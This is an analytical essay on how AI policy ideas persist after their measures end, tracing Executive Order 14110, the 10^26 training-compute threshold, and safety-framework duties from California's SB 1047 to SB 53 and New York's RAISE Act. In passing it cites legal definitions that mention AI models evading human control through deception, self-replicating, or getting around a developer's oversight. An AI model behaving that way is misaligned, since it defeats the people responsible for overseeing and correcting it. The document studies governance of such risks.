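# How AI policy ideas outlast the measures that carried them

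## What it means for a policy idea to outlive its measure

Governments steer artificial intelligence (AI) through executive orders, statutes, regulations and official memoranda. Each of these is a measure, a specific legal or administrative act with a date and an issuing authority. A template is a part of a measure that a drafter could reuse in another text, such as a definition of which AI models the rules cover, a numerical threshold, a duty to report or a testing procedure.

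AI policy measures can be short-lived. In the United States, a new president revoked the main federal measure on AI less than fifteen months after his predecessor signed it, and California's governor vetoed a much-disputed state bill. Whether the ideas in these measures lasted longer is a separate question, and it matters to people who want AI development to go safely and have to divide money and careers between policy work and technical research.

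### The argument from revocation

The case against policy work on grounds of durability goes roughly like this:

1. A measure has force only while whoever holds the relevant authority leaves it in place.
2. For an executive order that authority is one person, so a new president can undo years of work with one signature.
3. Nobody can do the same to a published technical result. If a researcher publishes a way of detecting deception in a model, no election takes the method out of circulation.
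4. So, other things equal, a year of policy work leaves less behind than a year of research.

Few people seem to have written down exactly this argument, but there are related claims on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their money and careers. A commenter on *Stop donating to AI safety research* reports a "general belief that policy is less tractable than technical improvement", but suspects that policy would do more against the largest risks. Tractability is about how hard a policy is to win, whereas the argument above is about what remains after it has been won. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) favours policy and advocacy over technical research because they are more neglected, which also has no bearing on how long the gains last.

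Step 2 is true of executive orders but much less true of statutes, which take an act of Congress to repeal. Step 3 has a bigger problem. A published result stays published, but it protects nobody until a company uses it. *Building technology to drive AI governance* makes the related point that technical work inside companies does little to shift the wider incentives of AI development. The argument therefore compares a published paper with a rule in force. It would be fairer to compare a published result with a published draft, since neither can be unpublished, and a technique in use with a law in force. A company can drop a costly safety technique about as fast as a president can revoke an order, and it doesn't have to announce the change.

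### Executive Order 14110 and its revocation

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), sets out eight guiding principles, from safety and security to international leadership, and gives federal agencies a long list of tasks. Harris and Jaikaran (2024) counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, a briefing from the US Congress's research service. They found 27 requirements under safety and security.

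The tasks varied. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had to write guidelines for developing AI safely. The State Department and the Department of Homeland Security had to streamline visas for AI workers and students. The White House science office had to write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency management, had to issue guidance on agencies' own use of AI.

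Most of this bound only the government. The main exception was that Biden told the Commerce Department to require companies developing certain powerful models to report on their training, their test results and who owned the resulting data. He based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, an older statute that gives presidents powers over industry.

The order also defined the models that worried its drafters, which it called "dual-use foundation models". Such a model was trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from the data without human labels), and had at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses. It also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear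 weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against those uses. The definition is a good example of a template because any legislature could copy it whole.

The order used a compute threshold to decide which models fell under the reporting duty. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. More recent US laws and bills place duties on a "frontier developer", a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and further duties on "large" frontier developers, which also meet a financial test.

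Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did so through section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148 (Federal Register, 2025), which lists it between an order on vaccination requirements for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. Trump confirmed this in a letter to the Speaker of the House on 17 March 2025, which prefaces the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The law firm Akin Gump, in *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, mistakenly credits Executive Order 14179, signed three days later, with revoking several Biden-era directives. The mistake is easy to make because that order's purpose clause says it revokes certain AI policies (Federal Register, 2025), but its fifth section already refers to "the revoked Executive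 Order 14110". Biden's AI order was one of 78 orders and memoranda that Trump later said he had rescinded on 20 January, according to the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*.

Revoking the order did not cancel everything agencies had done under it. Executive Order 14148 directed two White House councils to review those actions and to rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate, and Executive Order 14179 set up a separate review for AI.

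Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, sorted the output that same week in ARI's *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next*. It distinguished standalone projects, guidelines, programmes and regulations. Standalone projects were documents and tools already out in the world, such as NIST's profile of the risks of generative AI, and ARI expected most of them to survive. It thought the rest more exposed:

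- Guidelines, such as OMB's guidance to agencies, stayed in play, but Trump had already ordered OMB to revise its memoranda within 60 days.
- Programmes, such as a pilot that gave researchers computing power and data, would probably carry on with existing projects and might take no new ones.
- Regulations were the weakest. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to put the reporting duty into practice, and never issued a final version. A general freeze on new rules, which Trump also ordered on 20 January, stopped it there.

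Other observers disagreed about how much had changed. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*, judged that agencies had essentially finished the order's tasks, so the repeal had "little substantive impact". Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported an immediate halt to key safety and transparency requirements. Both can be right, since the Council was looking at the tasks Biden had set for agencies and Bloomberg Government at duties on companies. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, made a similar distinction in its report, which said that finished reports and recommendations would probably stay unless agencies replaced them, while rulemaking and the sharing of safety-test results stopped. This offers little comfort to anyone mainly worried about dangerous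 models, because the provisions that bound developers were the ones that stopped.

Between Trump's election and his inauguration, Axios predicted that his promised repeal of Biden's executive order on AI could be "more of a rebrand than a repeal". By then, agencies had met more than 100 of the order's deadlines, and Axios thought that work would be hard to reverse. It said Trump might make real changes to the reporting duty and the rules on government purchasing.

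This forecast has held up in some places. The US AI Safety Institute, a body at NIST that tests advanced models, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Biden's order had not created the institute, which ARI pointed out rested on older Commerce Department powers. That is one reason it survived the order's revocation. By May 2026 the Trump administration, which had revoked the order, was considering oversight of advanced models before release, according to Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026). Trump signed an order with a voluntary framework on 2 June, as Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

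### Three strengths of the reply

People who defend policy work against the argument from revocation can reply that the ideas survive the measure. That claim has at least three versions, some stronger than others, and people often present evidence for a weaker version as if it supported a stronger one.

The claim that drafts remain available for anyone to consult is plainly true. AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies, labels the order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* defunct but still indexes it under 22 governance strategies and nine risk factors. But availability is worth little by itself, since most archived policy documents are available and hardly anyone opens them.

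The reuse claim is that later drafters do take up old drafts, and that this makes the next measure quicker to produce. The second part is much harder to show. A copied definition is enough to prove reuse, but to prove that it saved time, one would need some idea of how long the later drafters would have taken without it. Groups that write model legislation rely on something like this claim, since a finished text is ready whenever a legislator wants one. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small advocacy organisation in Washington, published a complete bill in April 2024, the "Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024", which Zvi Mowshowitz discussed in *RTFB*.

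The drafts-only claim is that the lasting output of policy work is drafts, not enacted measures. If this were true, a vetoed bill would be worth as much in the long run as a signed one, and advocates would not need to worry about votes.

Nobody seems to defend the drafts-only claim outright, and people who write drafts for a living have reasons not to. When CAIP ran short of money, its director, Green-Lowe, appealed for donations in *Please Donate to CAIP*. He warned that closing would damage the group's relationships with Congress and make it harder for later advocates to get a hearing. The model bill would have survived the closure, so he was asking for money to preserve those relationships and that access, though one would expect to read this in a fundraising appeal.

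A policy template that comes back after three years binds nobody during those years, and its return does not make up for that loss. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, told IAPP in January 2025 that it was unclear whether any of the order's safety measures would return in another format. He expected the reversal to embolden companies to pause safety measures in the meantime.

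### How measures end

Several different things can happen to a measure or a proposal, and they leave different remains.

- Revocation is the formal withdrawal of a measure in force, as with Executive Order 14110. Agencies may already have run its procedures, so there is experience to draw on as well as text.
- A veto stops a bill that a legislature has passed. The California bill ended this way in 2024. Legislators have argued over every line of such a text, but no agency has ever tried to apply it.
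- Replacement means that a new text takes over from an old one. Trump's instruction to revise two OMB memoranda, M-24-10 and M-24-18, was an instruction to replace.
- A lapse occurs when officials never finalise a proposal, as with the Commerce Department's reporting rule.

An idea's survival is more impressive when its measure was vetoed than when it was revised. Officials who revise a memorandum work from the old one, so some of it is likely to carry over. A clause that returns after a veto, in another state and under another sponsor, doesn't have that advantage.

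A state law can also lose its force through preemption, when federal law displaces it. A federal "floor" leaves stricter state laws in force, while a "ceiling" displaces them.

### Telling descent from coincidence

Two texts can resemble each other because one drafter copied from the other, because both copied from an older source, or because both faced the same problem and arrived at the same answer. Only the first is descent, and four kinds of evidence help distinguish it from the other two.

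Dates can rule out descent but can't establish it. Shared wording is better evidence if it is unusual. Scholars who trace the copying of old manuscripts look for shared mistakes, since two scribes rarely make the same slip independently, and an odd phrase or arbitrary number that appears in two statutes is similar evidence. Shared drafters or sponsors show that the later author knew the earlier text. Explicit citation is usually the strongest evidence, but it depends on why the earlier text is cited.

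Executive Order 14179 shows how these tests can mislead. It would pass them as a descendant of Executive Order 14110 because it came later, cites that order by number, and defines "artificial intelligence" in the same way. But it cites the earlier order to dismantle what agencies had done under it, and both orders take their definition from 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), which Congress passed as part of the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. Trump's order could therefore have used the same definition even if Biden had never issued his.

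Common sources are a general problem in this field, because Biden's order built on earlier ones. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution told IAPP that its broad strokes resembled Trump's first-term orders on AI, which planned for agencies to use AI that is trustworthy, safe and protective of privacy. ARI noted that Michael Kratsios, whom Trump had just nominated to run the White House science office, had helped write a first-term order that Biden's team later built on. So when a federal text from 2025 or 2026 resembles the 2023 order, its drafters may have consulted or remembered the earlier Trump documents rather than drawn on Biden's.

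### Grades of persistence

A template persists when it reappears in a later measure or proposal. The degree of persistence depends on whether the later text keeps its wording, its number, or only its function.

Suppose a town passes a rule that "any self-propelled delivery device heavier than 40 kilograms shall display a registered number", and a new council repeals it. Some years later, three neighbouring towns pass their own rules. Ashby reuses the original sentence, so the wording persists. Barrow keeps only the 40-kilogram threshold, above which it requires insurance for "pavement vehicles". Corley keeps only the function, which is to let an injured pedestrian find out whose robot it was. It has no weight threshold or number plates, but requires owners to file each robot's serial number with the police.

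The grade does not measure whether a later rule was derived from the repealed one. Ashby and Barrow may both have taken their 40-kilogram figure from a national standard on lifting heavy objects, in which case the repealed rule contributed nothing. But Corley's councillors may have started from the repealed rule and rewritten it completely.

Function is also the grade most open to abuse. If the original rule's function is defined as "making robots safer", nearly every later rule about robots counts as a survival, and the claim that policy ideas persist can't be proved wrong. A claim at this grade needs a narrow definition of the function, such as letting a victim trace the owner, and some independent evidence that the later drafters knew the earlier text.

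## The training-compute threshold

Numbers are the easiest templates to trace because drafters often keep them even when they reword everything else. Executive Order 14110 set the compute threshold for its reporting duty at 10^26, and the same number has since appeared in three state laws, a Korean decree and a bill in Congress.

### What the order counted

The order told the Commerce Department to decide which models and computing clusters companies had to report, and to update the criteria regularly. Until Commerce did so, the text in the Federal Register supplied defaults:

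- A model fell under the duty if its training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations".
- For a model that learned mainly from biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, the line was 10^23, a thousand times lower.
- A computing cluster fell under the duty if its machines sat in one data centre, exchanged data at over 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

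The word "integer" is presumably there because chips can also do arithmetic on whole numbers, and a developer could otherwise have used it to keep part of its training out of the count. The cluster test is fairly consistent with the model test. A cluster at the threshold would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full theoretical speed, or about a month at a more realistic 40% of that speed. Building one would take roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

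The reports also had to cover how companies protected a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Until NIST published guidance on such tests, companies had to report any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real events and self-replication.

The order also used the 10^26 threshold in a separate provision on cloud computing. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained models above that threshold on the same kind of cluster.

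### The Commerce Department's reporting rule

The Defense Production Act lets a president collect information to study whether US industry can supply the national defence. Commerce therefore had to present the reporting duty as a study of the defence industry. In its proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), it explained that makers of aircraft, signals equipment and cybersecurity software would need to build advanced models into their products, so the government had to know who was developing such models and how reliable they were. That rationale is a slightly awkward basis for a duty that most people valued for safety reasons, although the proposal also mentions accidents and foreign adversaries.

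Commerce had already sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it believed were developing such models. The rule would have made this routine. A company that had carried out a training run above 10^26, or planned one within six months, would have notified Commerce each quarter and then had 30 days to answer detailed questions. Once it had no such activity to report, it would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the work would take them 5,000 hours a year in total.

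The proposal kept the 10^26 threshold but changed several related provisions. Commerce raised the networking speed in the cluster test to 300 gigabits per second, dropped the requirement that the machines sit in one data centre, and left biological models to a separate survey. It also defined training to include fine-tuning, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a developer adjusts a model using people's ratings of its answers.

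The proposal lapsed, but Commerce's power to survey industry comes from the statute and a 2012 delegation by President Obama, both of which predate Biden's order. A later administration could probably send out a similar survey without reviving that order.

### Whether any model crossed the line

In September 2024 the Commerce Department wrote that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". According to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 operations. The threshold was about five times that.

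Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, seems to be the first general model known to have crossed the threshold. Musk announced in early January 2025 that its pre-training was complete, and the research group Epoch AI has estimated its total training compute at several times 10^26 operations. If that estimate is right, the model crossed the threshold while the order was still in force, but xAI didn't release it until February, four weeks after the revocation.

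The threshold for biology models was lower relative to existing models. In 2024 the US company EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a protein model trained with about 10^24 operations, ten times the threshold.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) credits the order with showing that governments can administer reporting duties based on computation, but notes that the accuracy of the reports remains untested. Even that credit seems generous, since the government ran one survey and hardly any models were above the main threshold.

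### Later uses of 10^26

| Measure | Date | Number | Added financial test | Duty triggered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | 10^26 (10^23 for biology) | None | Report training, security and test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| Commerce reporting rule | September 2024 | 10^26 | None | Quarterly notification | Lapsed |
| California SB 1047 | Passed August 2024 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Safety protocol | Vetoed September 2024 |
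| California SB 53 | September 2025 | 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million for "large" developers | Transparency; safety framework if large | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Signed December 2025, amended 2026 | 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million for "large" developers | Safety framework if large | Takes effect January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act and decree | January 2026 | 10^26 | None | Risk assessment and incident response | In force |
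| Illinois SB 315 | 2026 | 10^26 | A financial test for "large" developers | Safety framework if large | Enacted |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion for "large" developers | Safety framework and audit if large | Bill in Congress |

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, when Biden's order was three months old and still in force, so the bill was not a revival. It used the order's compute threshold and its phrase "integer or floating-point operations". After the veto, Wiener used both again in SB 53, and the revoked order's wording reached California law through a vetoed bill. Trump's revocation came too late to interrupt this, because Wiener had first copied the wording eleven months earlier.

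The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, takes the trail back to Washington. It has the order's phrase, and it also has a sentence close to one in SB 53 that counts computation from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The order had no such sentence, so here the nearer ancestor is almost certainly the California law. (The bill as printed gives the number as "10✖26", which read literally is 260 operations. This is presumably a typesetting slip.)

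Governor Gavin Newsom had criticised the threshold in his veto message, writing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might prove as dangerous. He also asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommended that officials be able to change both the values and the metrics. Newsom then signed SB 53 with the same number. Because he had already named the threshold as a fault, its return is better evidence of persistence than it would be if nobody had noticed it.

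The financial tests did change. SB 1047 based its test on the cost of training a model. New York's legislature originally used a similar $100 million test in the RAISE Act, then replaced it with California's revenue test when it amended the act. The FRONTIER bill combines revenue with spending on AI, and adds a "very large" tier for developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months.

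South Korea's threshold is weaker evidence of descent from the American one. The legislature left the number to a presidential decree, and the science ministry chose 10^26, adding conditions on how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people. When the Act took effect, officials said that no existing model met all the requirements. Only the number matches the American text, and by 2025 a Korean official could have found 10^26 in many places.

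The order also set a separate threshold for biological models and required large computing clusters to be reported, but none of the three state laws does either.

### Where the number came from

Biden's order does not explain why it set the threshold at 10^26. Its drafters most likely wanted a round number just above the largest models of 2023, so that the duty would apply to the next generation of models but to none already released. Belfield likewise describes it as a threshold for training runs larger than any yet carried out, and by September 2024 he thought it had "emerged as a standard". He expected it to rise over time so that it would affect only a few systems.

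Nothing about AI risk makes 10^26 the natural choice. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which specify thresholds. Their limits on total training computation range from 10^22, above which a developer would need a licence or monitoring, to 10^27, above which training would be prohibited. None is 10^26. Some spread is expected, because these proposals have different purposes from a reporting law. But the spread makes it more likely that the repeated use of 10^26 in American texts is due to copying rather than independent choice.

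SB 1047's $100 million threshold also seems to correspond roughly to the 10^26-operation threshold. An H100 working at 40% of its peak performs about 4×10^14 operations a second, so 10^26 operations take around 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, they cost about $140 million.

### The European Union's 10^25

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act sets a lower threshold, 10^25 operations. Negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, about five weeks after Biden signed his order, and it entered into force in August 2024. The EU and the US therefore adopted compute thresholds at about the same time, so the Act is not evidence that the idea revived after the US revoked its order.

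The European Commission said at the time that 10^25 would capture the most advanced models, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The American drafters had apparently set their threshold just above the same models. That would explain most of the tenfold difference, even if both sides agreed about which models are dangerous.

The threshold also works differently in EU law, where a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission added 10^23 as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, a category with much lighter duties.

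The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) welcomes the speed of this procedure but notes that it doesn't specify how to choose the new number. Erben and colleagues, whose work Ansari summarises, recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically.

### A worked example

A common estimate of training computation is

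C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in training. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N is the number in use.

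Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, trains a model with 300 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens:

6 × (3×10^11) × (5×10^13) = 9×10^25

Larkfield is just below the American threshold. It then uses another 2×10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the developer's software rewards good answers. This brings the total to 1.1×10^26. Larkfield has annual revenue of $200 million and has spent $1.5 billion on AI development in three years.

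- Under the Commerce rule it would have had to notify the government, since the rule counted fine-tuning as training.
- SB 1047 would probably have covered the model, because at $2 per chip-hour the computation cost about $150 million.
- Larkfield is a frontier developer in California, New York and Illinois. It is too small to be a "large" one under the $500 million test in California and New York, and so escapes the duty to publish a safety framework there.
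- Under the FRONTIER bill it would be a large frontier developer.
- In South Korea it meets the computation condition, which leaves the others.
- In the EU it became subject to the presumption about a ninth of the way through pre-training.

If the price of computation halved, the same training would cost about $75 million and fall outside SB 1047, though the model would be just as capable.

Real developers have a harder time counting compute. The EU's guidelines let them estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, applies this method and estimates the fraction at 0.85 for continued pre-training but 0.35 for the first stage of reinforcement learning. Using 0.85 for both would overstate the compute used in that reinforcement learning stage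 by a factor of 2.4. *Thomson* also counts 32 extra chips that ran another model to score the answers. Such choices could determine whether a model near a threshold falls above or below it, and Ansari points out that no jurisdiction has an independent technical way to check a developer's figure.

### What the number has stopped measuring

The case for a threshold based on training computation is mostly practical. Regulators would rather act on what a model can do, but as Belfield notes, people often learn that only after training or even after release. A company can estimate computation before training starts, and few companies can afford enough of it to concern regulators. Trump's June 2026 order uses a classified capability benchmark instead of computation.

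The computation needed to reach a given level of capability keeps falling, which is a problem for a fixed threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates that it falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. Even at the lowest rate, a capability that needed 10^26 operations in October 2023 would need about 4×10^24 three years later, which is below the EU's threshold as well. *The Closing Window* concludes that governments must lower their thresholds, and that if the trend continues, dangerous models will eventually need so little computation that the approach stops working.

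An early warning came on the day Trump revoked the order, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that it reported to be comparable to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests. R1's base model used 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula above, that is about 3.3×10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the American threshold. Reinforcement learning added more, but far too little to reach the threshold.

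R1 also illustrates a problem that reinforcement learning poses for the threshold. The state laws' wording counts this training, which improves on the order's bare "trained using". But *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) observes that teaching a model to reason at length can take very little extra compute relative to the improvement it brings. Adding that compute to the total therefore may not push a model over the threshold, even when the training changes what the model can do.

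A training-compute threshold also leaves out inference, the computation a model performs when someone uses it. Without further training, a developer can have a model think for longer, or produce many answers and pick the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that uses more computation at inference. The factor of 100 is an illustration rather than a measurement, so it should not carry much weight, but it is hard to dispute that more inference can make up for less training. Ansari also reports researcher Sara Hooker's view that the relationship between training computation and risk was never stable.

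*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes using a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference computation. This would track capability better but lose much of the threshold's convenience. A developer knows roughly how much training it has planned, but not how long its customers will later let the model run.

### Whether the threshold should rise or fall

Defenders of the threshold can reply that it only has to identify which companies deserve a closer look. For that purpose, the growth of the largest training runs matters more than the efficiency of the smallest dangerous one. Ansari's hardware paper estimates that frontier training computation doubles about every six months, which would mean a 64-fold increase in three years. On this view, a fixed threshold will cover too many models over time. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025),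 forecast that between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028, and between 103 and 306 will exceed 10^25. They found that a threshold set relative to the largest run to date would give a much steadier count of around 14 to 16 models a year.

The financial tests partly address the growing number of models above the threshold by keeping the heavier duties on a few rich companies. They do not address efficient models from smaller companies.

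So the threshold should probably go down if it is meant to mark a fixed level of danger, and up if it is meant to mark the handful of developers at the frontier. The laws mostly leave this unsettled and rely on someone to update the figure later. Biden's order allowed Commerce to raise or lower it. SB 53 has California's technology department recommend changes to the definitions each year, but the legislature has to enact them. In addition to models above the threshold, an early draft of SB 1047 covered any model that could be expected to perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Wiener removed that clause during the bill's passage and added the $100 million test, which made the rule clearer and narrower but removed its protection against algorithmic progress.

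Under the FRONTIER bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the computation threshold or the financial ones by regulation, and would have to consider at least every two years whether an increase was warranted. The official could not lower any of them. This is odd because the bill's criteria require the official to take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency and to cover the models that present catastrophic risk. If a model trained with 10^25 operations turned out to present such a risk, the official could not bring it under the bill by lowering the threshold, and Congress would have to pass another law.

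## Published safety frameworks, from a vetoed bill to three state laws

The compute threshold only determines which developers a law covers. The main duty the state laws place on large developers is to write, publish and follow a safety framework, a document that explains how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. Companies had such documents before any legislature asked for them.

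### The companies' own policies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy consisted largely of conditional promises. If tests showed that a model had a particular dangerous capability, such as giving serious help to someone building a biological weapon, Anthropic would pause unless it had stronger safeguards. OpenAI followed with a Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with a Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

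That same month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The frameworks were to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Nobody could enforce these promises, and a company that published a weak framework risked little more than bad press.

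### The protocol in SB 1047

When Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the Anthropic and OpenAI policies were a few months old and the Seoul commitments didn't yet exist. His term for a safety framework was "safety and security protocol". The bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), defines this as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing a model's risks throughout its life.

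A developer had to have the protocol in place before it began training a covered model. Among other things, the protocol had to:

- specify protections that would, if they worked, satisfy a legal duty to take reasonable care against "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon and cyberattacks on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage;
- describe how the developer would test for an unreasonable risk of such harm, including the risk from later modifications to the model;
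- state its requirements clearly enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had met them.

The developer also had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, review the protocol every year and publish a redacted copy. California's attorney general could demand the full version.

The bill also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. So a developer that fully followed its own protocol could still have broken the law if the protocol was too weak for the model.

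### Newsom's veto and his working group

Earlier in September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom had told a conference audience that the bill could have "a chilling effect on the industry", according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Governor Vetoes Bill to Create First-in-Nation AI Safety Measures*. Newsom's reasons for the veto, set out on 29 September in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), were mostly about scope. Besides his complaint about the threshold, he objected that the bill took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He also wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

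Newsom wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted", and he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. None of these objections was to safety protocols as such, so the protocol's return is less surprising than the threshold's.

Newsom then convened the working group that wrote the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Li had lobbied against SB 1047. Even so, the group's draft was surprisingly close to the principles of the vetoed bill, in the view of MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). (MultiState tracks state legislation.)

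The final report, in June 2025, recommended that developers be open about their models' risks and how they reduce them. It drew a comparison with tobacco companies, which hid their knowledge that smoking caused lung cancer. The report probably made the idea easier for Newsom to accept, since he could take it from his own experts instead of from a bill he had vetoed.

### SB 53 and the move to disclosure

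Wiener's next bill, SB 53, began in early 2025 mainly as a whistleblower bill, and the state Senate passed it in that form. In July, after the working group had reported, he added a duty to publish a "safety and security protocol", the name he had used in SB 1047. MultiState noted that he described one change from that bill as "No liability". In September he renamed the document a "frontier AI framework". Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

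The evidence that SB 53 descends from SB 1047 is very strong. The two bills had the same author. An official analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lists SB 1047 among the bill's inspirations, along with the EU's AI Act and the working group's report. It names the sponsors as Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and Secure AI Project, the first two of which had also sponsored SB 1047.

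AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) has the full text. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten topics, including:

- how it defines the capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and tests for them;
- what it does to reduce the risk, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
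- how it protects unreleased model weights from theft;
- how it manages risks from internal use, such as a model getting around the company's oversight.

Many of SB 1047's provisions remain. The definition of a framework opens with the bill's phrase "documented technical and organizational protocols". The developer must still review the document every year and publish any material change within 30 days, and may still redact trade secrets. It must now also publish a justification for each material change.

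SB 53 dropped SB 1047's duty of reasonable care and its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. SB 1047 would have let a court consider whether a developer's protections were good enough, while SB 53 lets it consider whether the developer published a framework covering the ten topics, whether it followed that framework, and whether it made false statements about the risks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. A remnant of the old duty appears in the law's nonbinding opening findings, where the legislature observes that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care".

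Wiener made further concessions before the final vote. He cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Large developers have annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. He also let developers send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services in confidence, instead of publishing them.

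These concessions didn't win over the main trade groups, though Anthropic supported the bill. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet wanted more amendments. Some of these groups may not have had time to react to the latest changes.

### New York borrows from California twice

State senator Andrew Gounardes and assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which dates from March 2025. SB 53 had no framework duty yet, so the California text available to copy was the vetoed SB 1047. The version before the New York State Senate required a "safety and security protocol" detailed enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain whether the requirements of the safety and security protocol have been followed". SB 1047 contains that fourteen-word phrase verbatim. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible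 AI Safety and Education Act* describes another requirement, that developers keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and SB 1047 has a nearly identical one.

New York's legislature passed this version in June 2025. Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025) explains that the bill banned deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The same ban had been the central prohibition in SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed nine months earlier.

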